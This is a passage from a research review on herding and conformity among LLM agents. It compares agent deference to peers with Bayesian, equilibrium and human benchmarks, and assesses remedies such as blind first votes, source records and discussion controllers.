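When agents choose in turn, acting on one's own signal also helps later agents, which economists call an information externality. Suppose 100 agents in the basic cascade model, with q = 0.7, all use the same public weight. With the Bayesian weight, they start to follow the others once one option leads by two, and on average 16 of them choose wrongly. The average number of wrong choices is lowest, at about five, if they wait for a lead of five, which corresponds to a public weight between 0.2 and 0.25. In a group of ten, waiting for a lead of three instead of two makes almost no difference, because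 few agents are left to benefit. The best weight for a group therefore depends on how many agents have yet to choose.

*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version. In its model, signals vary in strength, and very strong ones occasionally appear. Agents read their own signals correctly but may misjudge the quality of everyone else's. If they underrate others slightly, each agent does worse than it could given what it sees, but its choices reveal more about its own signal. Wrong herds then break up, and the expected number of wrong choices stays finite even in an infinite sequence of agents. If agents overrate others, a wrong herd can last forever. If they underrate others too much, even a correct herd can't last, because a later agent always overrules it.

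Suppose the chance of getting a private signal that puts the probability of an answer below a small number p is roughly proportional to p^α, so that a higher α means strong signals are rarer. Learning succeeds if agents overestimate the others' α by more than 0 but less than 1, and these boundaries are exact.

### People as a benchmark

Comparing AI agents with people shows how the agents differ from the groups they might replace, but people are biased too. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, had 288 people play a two-person version of Morris and Shin's game. The computer drew a number between 50 and 450. Both players saw the same public signal, and each also saw a private one. Every signal was within 10 of the true number, so public and private signals were equally precise. Players lost points for choosing a number far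 from the true one, far from their partner's choice or both, depending on r.

| Coordination motive r | Public share under Bayes' rule | Public share in equilibrium | Public share that people used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 47–49% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 57% | 51–52% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 52–59% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 67–82% |

The ranges cover averages from different sets of sessions and, except at r = 0, from the first and second halves of each treatment. At r = 1, any rule that both players follow is an equilibrium, and the table shows the one that relies on the public signal.

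People weighed the signals almost perfectly when they had no reason to match each other, and gave the public signal more weight when they did, though less than equilibrium requires. Cornand and Heinemann suggest that people reason about others only two steps deep. At r = 0.5, someone who expects a partner to weigh both signals equally should give the public signal 62.5%, which is closer to what people did than the equilibrium weight is. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports a later experiment that also found a weaker reaction than theory predicts, and attributes this partly to people not paying attention to public signals.

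Human bias also changes direction between tasks. In most sequential experiments, people rely too much on their own signals. But *Learning Through Imitation* describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people moved four at a time and would have done better by ignoring everyone before them. The second four had each already used the first four's choices, so later players should have subtracted some of those earlier choices to avoid counting them repeatedly, but they rarely did. An AI agent that behaved exactly as people do would rely too little on others in most sequential tasks and too much in tasks like this one.

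### One agent, four verdicts

If the agent in the migration example reports 33 days, it has given the forecast a share of about 57%, as people did on average in Cornand and Heinemann's main sessions at r = 0.5. This table shows the average squared error when all nine agents use the share in that row, scaled so that a single signal has an error of 1.

| Benchmark | Public share | Report | One agent's error | Error of the nine-agent average | Verdict on a report of 33 |
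|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 35 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Slightly too close to the forecast |
| Equilibrium with r = 0.5 | 67% | 30 | 0.56 | 0.46 | Not close enough |
| Best for the average of nine | 10% | 47 | 0.82 | 0.10 | Much too close |
| People | 57% | 33 | 0.51 | 0.35 | Normal |

Moving from the Bayesian share to the human share adds only 2% to an agent's own error but almost a quarter to the error of the group's average. A departure too small to matter in tests of single agents can therefore greatly increase the error of a system that averages their answers.

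Bayes' rule is still the right benchmark for testing whether agents misjudge evidence. But a system's designer may care more about the group's accuracy, and by that standard even perfectly Bayesian agents rely too much on each other.

### What existing measures can and cannot detect

Many experiments don't state a benchmark. *LLMs Trust Their Own* shows each model seven peers who all give the same wrong answer, then compares the model's conformity rate with the roughly 32% that Solomon Asch found in 1951. Asch's subjects compared the lengths of lines, which they could judge almost perfectly on their own. A model that conforms equally often on hard questions may be behaving reasonably.

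*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a "conformity index", the share of agents that adopt the majority's label. This index measures agreement but not its cause.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) compares agents with an equilibrium benchmark in a game where they choose between a joint option and a safe one. Under the benchmark, an agent should choose the joint option once it is confident enough that the others will. The researchers can't observe an agent's confidence, so they estimate it from earlier public reports and leave out turns with no earlier reports.

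| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity rate after unanimous wrong peers | Whether peers can override an agent's answer | How far the agent should have moved, and whether it also follows peers who are right |
| Resistance and receptivity | Whether an agent distinguishes right peers from wrong ones | The correct rate of change, unless the reliability of both sides is clear |
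| Weights from a regression on log-odds | Departures from Bayes' rule, separately for private and public signals | The motive, and the behaviour of a whole group |
| Choices when the evidence is balanced | Unequal weights, without relying on stated confidence | The size of the difference, and whether it is only a tie-breaking habit |
| Majority force | How strongly agents move towards a majority | Whether the majority deserved to be followed |
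| Conformity index | Agreement | Whether copying or shared evidence caused it |
| Divergence, unpredictability and self-correction | How visible choices change a group's result, and whether it recovers | Overweighting, because rational cascades also change results and may not recover |
| Match with an equilibrium benchmark | Whether actions suit a game that rewards coordination | Whether a mismatch comes from wrong beliefs or a poor response to them |

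### What a sound test needs

Each agent needs its own independent signal of known reliability, as in the test proposed in the previous section. Exam questions don't provide this, because nobody knows exactly how reliable a model's own knowledge is. *DarkForest* (2026), which describes a method for combining several models' answers, notes that such a system can't distinguish between agreement based on independent evidence and agreement caused by a correlated error.

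The model must also treat the stated reliability as accurate. To check this, some trials should show it only one signal. If it accepts a stated reliability of 55%, it should report 55% confidence. The reliability should also vary within one story, for the reason the legal task showed. Trials should record both choices and confidence, because an agent's confidence can shift a long way towards its peers' view without changing its choice, or shift only slightly and change it.

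Scripted peers let an experimenter create situations that rarely arise naturally, such as four wrong choices in a row. Live peers produce the histories that a real group would, with mistakes that depend on earlier mistakes. To compare the two methods, the experimenter can record a live group's choices and show them to new agents as a script. If the new agents respond as the original ones did, findings from scripted peers are more likely to apply to real groups.

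An experimenter can separate an agent's wish to agree from its respect for the evidence by changing the reward for matching others while keeping the signals fixed. If the signals are equally precise, the public signal's share of the weight should rise from 50% to 57% and then 67% as the stated reward for matching, r, goes from 0 to 0.25 and 0.5. An agent that gives the public signal 60% at r = 0 is either misjudging the evidence or trying to agree even though the task doesn't reward it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), a study of six models, notes that much of the earlier research used only tasks with correct answers and so examined only informational influence.

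*Learning Through Imitation* uses a design that avoids much of the difficulty of calculating correct weights. Its 606 participants repeatedly guessed the colour of most of the balls in an urn, with a new draw after each guess. Some saw only their own draws, some also saw other people's guesses, some saw everyone's draws, and some saw everyone's draws and guesses. When every draw is visible, other people's guesses add no evidence, so their correct weight is zero. An AI agent in that position that changes its answer because of the guesses departs from Bayes' rule, however reliable the draws are.

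Such a departure may still be useful. Participants who saw both draws and guesses did better than those who saw only draws, although both groups had the same evidence. They relied on the guesses mostly when the draws were nearly even. People who make mistakes in adding up evidence can check their answers against other people's. A test should therefore report how much accuracy agents gained or lost, as well as how far they were from the Bayesian weight.

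Finally, the test needs groups that can't see each other's choices, and enough repetitions to distinguish bias from chance. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by randomly splitting their independent agents into two groups of 720 a thousand times and measuring how much the two groups differed. They ran eight worlds for each level of influence, but a test with right answers needs many more. With q = 0.7, a sequence of Bayesian agents ends in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time, while a sequence of agents that always copy the first choice does so 30% of the time. An experimenter would need about 60 separate sequences to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

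## Why the experiments disagree and whether better models herd less

Experiments on herding differ in when agents answer and what they see. In some, an agent chooses once, after seeing what other agents chose, while in others it answers first and then reconsiders. The agent may be told how reliable the earlier choices are, or it may see them only as a count, a price or a queue. These differences could make the same model appear to defer to others in one experiment and stick to its own answer in another.

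### Stated reliability and the agent's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, varied two of these features together. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then described a fictional language model as an adviser and gave its accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out. Half the prompts included Gemma's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". The researchers read Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, so they could question it again with no trace of its first answer, which is impossible with people.

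The Bayesian benchmark is simple here. An agent should switch to an opposing adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the agent's confidence in its own answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an agent should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
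| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, yet its disagreement overturned most answers in which the model had less than 77% confidence. That is equivalent to a shift of 1.2 in log-odds, whereas even an adviser that is right 70% of the time should cause a shift of only 0.85. Disagreement therefore swayed the model apart from any effect of the adviser's accuracy.

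The clinician, lawyer and analyst tasks show traces of the same pattern. With signals that were right 55%, 66.7% and 70% of the time, an adviser's verdict moved those models by 0.31, 0.46 and 0.60, where Bayes' rule gives 0.20, 0.69 and 0.85. A fixed pull from any disagreement would explain why overweighting appeared only in the task with the weakest signals. However, those tasks used a different scenario at each level of reliability, while Kumaran and colleagues varied the accuracy within one task. The results also differ in that Gemma's reaction grew faster than Bayes' rule prescribes as stated accuracy rose, while the reactions of the models in the three tasks grew more slowly.

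Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice raised it only 1.10 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry doesn't fit simple sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, because a sycophantic model would overweight both kinds of advice. Their benchmark treats the adviser's errors as independent of the model's, although they told the model in the prompt that both had learned from the same dataset. But shared errors can't explain the result for the 50% adviser, because they would give the model even more reason to trust its own answer when it is more accurate than the adviser.

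Showing the model its own answer had the opposite effect. When no advice followed, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, and Gemma never changed its answer. The last two columns of this table give the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's final confidence in its first answer after opposing advice and the Bayesian value.

| Model | Switched, own answer hidden | Switched, own answer visible | Confidence gap, hidden | Confidence gap, visible |
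|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 | −25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured | Not measured |

When Gemma 3 27B's answer is visible, two large errors happen to cancel on average, so an experimenter who tested only that condition would conclude that the model responds to criticism almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The errors don't cancel for GPT-4o, so visibility can't account for every disagreement between studies.

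Three further experiments narrowed down the cause. In the first, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed wrong answers 74.5% of the time and right ones 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. In the second, the cities were invented and the prompt gave all their latitudes, but the bias persisted. In the third, the prompt attributed the answer to another model, and the bias disappeared. The model changed that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

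An agent in a cascade has no earlier answer of its own, so its situation resembles the hidden condition, in which models overweight disagreement most. An agent in a discussion has usually already stated a view. De Marzo and colleagues found strong majority-following, but they left the agent's current opinion out of the prompt, and seeing it might have made the agent less likely to switch.

### Prices and queues

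In trading games, agents learn about earlier choices through a price, which changes what a rational agent should do. Suppose an asset pays $1 if A is right and nothing otherwise, and its price always equals the probability of A given the public evidence. With signals that are right 70% of the time, two purchases by earlier agents bring the price to 84 cents. A third agent whose signal favours B puts the probability of A at 70%, so it should sell. If its signal favours A, it puts the probability at 93% and should buy. It follows its own signal in both cases, although it gives the earlier choices their full weight. If the same agent saw two votes for A instead of a price, it would vote for A whatever its signal.

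Trading games are also less sensitive to overweighting than votes are. Assuming a private weight of 1, an agent that has seen two purchases will buy against its own signal only if its public weight is above 1.5. In a vote, any public weight above 1 changes what the second agent does. Agents with a moderate bias could therefore herd in a voting experiment but appear independent in a market. To test this, an experimenter could show the same agents the same earlier choices, once as a price and once as a count, and ask for a probability each time.

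A queue can also be both a cost to buyers and a signal of quality. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 models nine published experiments on business decisions, including one by Kremer and Debo in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product worth either $3.50 or nothing. Each week of waiting costs $1, and each purchase lengthens the wait for later consumers. In one version, nobody knows the product's value. In the other, each consumer has a 50% chance of knowing it, so the length of the queue is evidence about quality.

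With a one-week wait, buying is worthwhile if the chance of a good product is above 29%. The threshold rises to 57% at two weeks and 86% at three, and at four weeks even a good product isn't worth the wait. In the original experiment, the presence of informed buyers made people buy less often when there was hardly any queue, as diners avoid an empty restaurant, and more often when the queue was longer.

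No model reproduced both effects. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini treated a short queue as bad news. At a one-week wait, GPT-4 bought 100% of the time when no consumers were informed, but only 11.7% of the time when some might be. These models rarely bought at longer waits in either version, as if a longer queue meant only a longer wait. DeepSeek-V3 and the two largest Qwen models instead treated a longer queue as good news. They nearly always bought at one week. At three weeks, DeepSeek's purchase rate rose from 0.7% when no consumers were informed to 89.1% when some might be, and Qwen-32B's rose from 1.0% to 51.4%. Llama 70B treated a two-week queue as good news but almost never joined a longer one.

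Some smaller models failed at an earlier step, where informed consumers only have to compare two payoffs. Llama 3B chose correctly 39% of the time, and Llama 8B and Qwen-7B about 70%. Their purchases revealed little about quality, so an agent behind them in the queue would have been right to give those purchases little weight. Zhang and colleagues didn't use any model's reasoning mode, and all 11 models date from before 2025. Still, models of similar ability drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence, so a finding about how agents respond to a vote count may not apply to a queue, a price or a star rating.

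### Cues, roles and what the agent chooses to read

A count of earlier choices is also prominent in a prompt, and models may react to the prominence itself. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave models a decision task designed for people and added nudges, which are changes in presentation such as a default option, a suggestion or highlighted information. The models reacted much more strongly than people did. The published version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), reports that nudges pushed models towards both better and worse outcomes. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Some recent reasoning models came close to human sensitivity, but only in some configurations and with considerable computation.

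If agents respond this strongly to a default, some of what looks like deference to peers may be a reaction to any visible cue. The song experiment could test this by labelling songs with random numbers described as catalogue codes. If agents also favoured songs with high codes, the social meaning of the recommendation counts would explain less of the herding.

The agent's assigned role may also matter. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents acted as auditors and were given management's explanation for an unexpected figure. They kept to the audit team's estimate when the explanation had no supporting documents, and revised the estimate when three documents corroborated the explanation. Auditors are expected to distrust unsupported claims, so the role may have made the agents more sceptical than a neutral prompt would have.

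Experiments also differ in whether an agent receives all the evidence or has to look for it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), agents searched for an answer among documents that supported a right answer, a wrong one or neither, and the experimenters changed only the order of the first results. The order affected the answers of nine models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt supplied every document in full, nine of ten models showed no detectable effect of order. The searching agents didn't start with all the text, so the two conditions differed in more than search.

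Results for Claude Opus 5 suggest how this happens. An agent that weighs evidence well can still join a herd if the crowd determines which evidence it sees. When the misleading document came first, the model adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it also opened the document supporting the right answer, and in 43% of the trials where it didn't. The model chose what to open, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it fits the song study, where agents herded less when they could read more of the lyrics. In the clinician, lawyer and analyst tasks, by contrast, agents saw every signal.

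### Do better models herd less?

In the song experiment, more capable models tended to herd less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence from its independent choices with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of agentic work, coding, problem-solving and scientific reasoning. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence, where −1 would mean that divergence always fell as capability rose. Under weak influence it was −0.55, with a p-value of 0.051. These figures are imprecise because the experiment covered only 13 models. By a standard approximation, the weak-influence result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about −0.85. Unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent world, also fell with capability (−0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak).

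Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Four of the reasoning models diverged less under strong influence than every non-reasoning model. The exception was GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model tested. But the reasoning models also had higher capability scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of general ability. Reasoning also didn't stop models from using the counts. The songs' popularity came up in all of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning logs.

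Less herding also doesn't prove that a model gives others less weight. Suppose the recommendation counts add 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing a song for two different models. Reading the lyrics subtracts 1 for the first model and 2 for the second, which is more confident that its persona would dislike the song. Only the first model follows the crowd, although the counts influenced both equally.

Lower susceptibility did not guarantee self-correction either. Under strong influence, there was almost no self-correction on average, and the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the independent ranking did in all 13 models, including the most capable. Hashemi and colleagues expect models to become less susceptible on simple tasks such as recommending songs as they improve, but warn that harder tasks, direct persuasion and rewards for conforming could reverse this.

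Other studies found that better models follow others more, or found no clear pattern:

| Study | Evidence available to an agent | Result for more capable or larger models | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Song lyrics, a persona and recommendation counts | Diverged less from independent choices | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Only the opinions of others | Followed the majority more reliably | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
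| Bajaj and colleagues | A loan application and colleagues' reasons | Agreed more and corrected fewer errors | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, 2024 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Own knowledge and an adviser of stated accuracy | Mixed | Gemma 3, 2025 |

The task explains De Marzo and colleagues' result. The options were arbitrary, so even a capable model had no evidence to weigh against the majority. Weaker models behaved erratically rather than independently, and GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned against small majorities. Miscounting probably wasn't the reason, since the models differed little on simple counting tests. The majority force in this experiment therefore measures how consistently a model uses the one cue it has. The same consistency could make a model herd less when it also has good evidence of its own.

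The lending experiment is harder to reconcile with the song study, because a loan decision could be wrong and the larger models still almost never corrected an earlier agent. The small models corrected about 20% of errors but disagreed only about 10% of the time overall. If both figures cover the same decisions, the small models disagreed with wrong decisions more often than with right ones, so some of their disagreement was useful.

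Bajaj and colleagues also claim that sensitivity to the order of speakers persists or grows with scale, but in their figures it shrank, from a 59-point range in approval rates for the smallest model to about 22 points for the large ones. The large models didn't necessarily follow each other less. When later agents almost always repeat the first decision, the range reflects how differently the four roles judge applications when they speak first. The roles probably differed less when they ran on a larger model.

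Two other features of the lending study could produce more lock-in at larger sizes. Its agents read their colleagues' reasons, and a better model probably writes more convincing ones, so each large model faced stronger persuasion even though it was also better at judging it. The study also used 2024 models without a reasoning mode, whereas 11 of the 13 models in the song study came out in 2025 or later. The two studies could therefore seem to conflict over capability partly because they tested different generations of models.

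In the study of changes of mind, whether the larger model herds less depends on the measure. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 27B changed its answer after opposing advice less often than the 12B version did (73.8% against 85.0%). But its confidence fell 3.40 times as far as it should have, compared with 2.58 times for the smaller model. This ratio can mislead when a model starts out very confident. If a model is 95% sure and a 60% adviser disagrees, its confidence should drop to about 93%, so a fall to 88% is about three times too large.

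The newest models can reason well about evidence and still be sensitive to its order. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discounted overlapping reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated the correlation. But most of the 2026 models in the search experiment, which included Opus 5, were influenced by which document came first.

### Separating ability from deference

A sound test of overweighting needs independent signals whose reliability is stated. These signals also help in comparing models, because they give every model equally strong private evidence. With exam questions or song lyrics, a better model knows or notices more, so its private evidence is stronger. The comparison should include several sizes of model from one family, and each model should be tested with its reasoning mode on and off where possible.

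Each model would then face the same earlier choices in two tasks, one with private signals about a right answer and one with two arbitrary labels. If more capable models use information more consistently, their public weight should approach 1 in the first task while their majority force rises in the second. A public weight well below 1 would mean that they give their peers' choices too little weight, which would look like progress in any test where the peers are always wrong. Running each condition with the agent's own earlier answer visible and then hidden would show whether a low weight comes from better judgement or from a tendency to repeat that answer.

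The experimenter should also mix strong and weak models within a chain, so that each reads reasons written by the other. This would show whether strong models lock in because they are persuasive or because they are easily persuaded. If errors spread mainly when the strong model writes, its persuasiveness is the problem, and if they spread mainly when it reads, it is too easily persuaded. The chains should be long enough for late agents to overturn an early mistake, since the song study found that models that herd less don't necessarily recover more.

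## Whether herding can be reduced without losing useful influence

Most experiments on conformity surround an agent with peers who are wrong, so any change that makes the agent more stubborn looks like an improvement. In a real group, some peers are right, and an agent that ignores them misses their corrections. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires separate scores for resistance to wrong peers and receptivity to right ones.

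### Instructions that trade one for the other

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured both scores for six remedies. They tested 23 open-weight models on three sets of questions: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). Each model first answered every question alone. The researchers then asked again in a new prompt that listed the answers of four other AI assistants but not the model's own first answer. The four assistants all gave the same wrong answer if the model had been right, and the right answer if it had been wrong.

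Without any remedy, average resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA. Receptivity rose across the same three benchmarks, from 59.6% to 70.0% to 94.3%. The models deferred most on the questions where they had the least knowledge to check an answer against.

The first two studies to propose remedies each introduced two. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduced "devil's advocate" and "question distillation", and *Do as we do, not as you think* (Weng et al., 2025) introduced "empowered persona" and "reflection". Hussain and Nielbo used single-turn versions of these four and added two of their own. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

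| Remedy | Change to the prompt | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One peer dissents with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question distillation | Focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered persona | You are an independent expert who doesn't defer | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
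| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | Change your answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first five remedies ask for an immediate answer. When resistance is plotted against receptivity, these remedies and the untreated condition fall close to one downward-sloping line on each set of questions. Hussain and Nielbo wrote anchored reconsideration to improve both scores, but it fell on the same line.

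A simple model shows why. Suppose an agent keeps its answer whenever its own evidence is stronger than a threshold set by its peers. That strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for right answers and on 1 for wrong ones. With a threshold of 1.5, the agent keeps 69% of its right answers (resistance) and gives up 69% of its wrong ones (receptivity). Telling the agent to defer less lowers the threshold. At a threshold of 1, resistance rises to 84% but receptivity falls to 50%. Both scores can rise together only if the curves overlap less, which requires better evidence about which answers are right. With centres at 2.5 and 0.5 and the threshold back at 1.5, both scores are 84%.

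Whether reflection is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are wrong. On MMLU, it saves 7.9 correct answers per 100 cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong, but loses 15.3 per 100 cases where the model is wrong and its peers are right. So it raises accuracy only if the first situation is almost twice as common as the second. For a model that is right 75% of the time alone, at least 39% of unanimous peer groups would have to be wrong for reflection to help, assuming that groups are wrong equally often whether or not the model would be right alone.

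The choice of model matters far more than any of these instructions. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, models gave up between 1.8% and 83.7% of their right MMLU answers for the peers' answer. But the same trade-off appears between models, since more accurate models tended to be more resistant and less receptive. Resistance on one kind of question also didn't carry over to another. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8% of its right answers on MMLU but 63% on SimpleQA.

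The devil's advocate results suggest that dissent helps because of what the dissenter says. When one of the four peers gave the right answer, the models followed the wrong majority on 15.3% of MMLU questions instead of 22.8%. When the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, average resistance to the majority hardly changed, and it fell in 14 of the 23 models. A designer who assigns one agent to disagree can't know in advance whether that agent will give the right answer or another wrong one.

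### Where reasoning improved both scores

Over all MMLU questions, the gains from reasoning first were too small to distinguish from chance. Hussain and Nielbo split the 57 subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on recall. On the derivable subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the recall subjects, it had no measurable effect on either. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did. The models were right only 37% of the time on GPQA, so they rarely completed a correct derivation, and SimpleQA answers cannot be derived.

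In the threshold model, a successful derivation moves the two curves apart because it is evidence that doesn't come from the peers. Step-by-step reasoning made the small models tested by Qu and colleagues less willing to adopt correct answers, possibly because many of the models' derivations failed.

The evidence for the split is only suggestive. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the pattern across datasets, and the 95% interval for the gain in receptivity runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points. A rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, which shows that the rule is clear, but the split still needs a test on new questions. Hussain and Nielbo expect a document search or a tool call to work better than reasoning because it doesn't depend on the model completing a derivation, but they haven't tested this.

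### Blind first votes

Another approach leaves the agents' weights alone and hides their peers' choices until each agent has answered, so no agent can defer to the others. In the basic cascade model with q = 0.7, a blind majority vote of nine agents is right about 90% of the time, compared with 84% when they choose in turn.

The gain shrinks when agents share errors. Suppose all nine agents receive the same signal on some fraction of questions, as copies of one model might when they share a blind spot, and independent signals on the rest.

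| Questions on which all agents share one signal | Nine agents in turn | Blind vote of nine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 90% | 6 points |
| A quarter | 81% | 85% | 5 points |
| Half | 77% | 80% | 3 points |
| All | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Shared errors reduce the reliability of a unanimous vote even more than they reduce overall accuracy. With independent signals, nine matching blind votes are right 99.95% of the time. If the agents all share a signal on half of the questions, nine matching votes are right only 71% of the time, barely more often than a single agent. The majority in a 6–3 split would be right 93% of the time, because agents disagree only when their signals are independent. Real errors are rarely shared so completely, but anyone who treats a unanimous vote as nearly certain needs to know how often the agents fail together.

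Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, tested independent first answers in discussions between Llama 3 agents. In the standard setup, one agent drafted an answer and the others could either improve it or write their own. Average accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, was 58.3% in this setup. It rose to 62.8% when every agent had to write its own first draft. Accuracy was 65.7% when agents also saw only the previous round's answers, so that no agent spoke first within a round. The 65.7% average excludes the consensus methods, which need an order of speakers, so the two improvements aren't strictly comparable.

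Blind votes are of little use in hidden-profile tasks, where no agent can work out the right answer from its own facts. The group also still needs a good way to combine the answers, as the lending experiment showed when a fifth agent approved nearly every application. If the agents then discuss the question, they may hold to their first answers, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models give up an answer less readily when they can see it. To reduce this effect, a system could keep the first votes for the final count but leave them out of the discussion prompts.

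### Evidence instead of verdicts

In both the basic cascade model and the hidden-profile tasks of Li and colleagues, groups did far better when agents shared their evidence as well as their verdicts.

But agents can share arguments without sharing evidence. In one of Kaesberg's variants, the agents could share their reasoning but not propose an answer. This should have stopped them from copying each other's answers, yet accuracy on StrategyQA fell to 51.9% and the final answers became more alike. These agents ran on the same model and had no private facts, so their arguments probably added persuasion but little information. Telling agents to pass on evidence is therefore most promising when they have read different documents or run different tests.

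Passing evidence around also multiplies copies of it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proved that it is impossible to tell from reports alone whether they share an origin. It also measured the effect of shared origins in more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read invented documents. One method of combining the reports treated them all as independent and became overconfident when they shared a source. As the number of reports from a single source rose from 1 to 32, the share of the method's uncertainty ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. When the researcher kept the number of reports fixed and drew them from up to 16 separate sources, the overconfidence disappeared.

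Filtering out similar reports didn't solve the problem. One such filter's estimate of the number of sources changed by 1.4 on average when only the presentation of the reports changed. A fourfold change in the true number of sources moved the estimate by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Similarity is an unreliable sign of a shared source because two agents can describe the same document in very different words, and two independent tests can produce almost identical reports.

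The alternative is to record where each report came from. The simplest record is a verified list of the original sources behind each report, and a fuller one also shows which reports draw on others. A system can then distinguish three analysts who predict a default after reading the same credit-rating report from three who have separately examined the firm's accounts, bank payments and suppliers.

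The record isn't enough to determine how much weight the reports deserve, because two agents can extract different facts from one document, and the weight also depends on how strongly their reading errors are correlated. In the experiment this correlation was 0.72, so by the formula given earlier for correlated sources, 32 such readings are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Even a perfect reading would reproduce any errors in the document. The record is also unreliable if agents can omit or invent sources, and it doesn't reveal blind spots that come from a shared model.

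### Controlling who speaks and when

Voting and consensus rules affect how much one agent's early answer can shape the result. Kaesberg compared several of these rules. With the small Llama 3 8B model, consensus did better than voting on MMLU-Pro (36% against 31%), but voting did much better at finding answers in a given text (57% against 44%). When the text didn't contain the answer, consensus did better because several agents in a row had to accept an invented answer before it could win. With the larger Llama 3 70B, group discussion rarely beat a single model that reasoned step by step.

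On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall with longer discussion before the vote and rise with more agents, though both trends were noisy. The voting rule can also fail when agents are too agreeable. Under approval voting, where an agent may support as many answers as it likes, 59% of the MMLU discussions with the smaller model ran to the five-round limit because so many votes were tied.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, replaced the fixed order of speakers with a controller. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each possible answer. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to measure how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated known facts, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence. It then picks one of four requests:

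- challenge the leading answer
- explain a disagreement
- supply a fact that nobody has mentioned
- bring in an agent that has said little

The first two requests go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.

On HiddenBench, the hidden-profile benchmark of Li and colleagues, average accuracy across 12 models was 83% with the best controller and 26% when agents spoke in a fixed rotation. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them reached 70%. On a second benchmark of travel-planning tasks, which Babu and colleagues generated themselves, accuracy was 65% with the same controller and 50% with fixed rotation.

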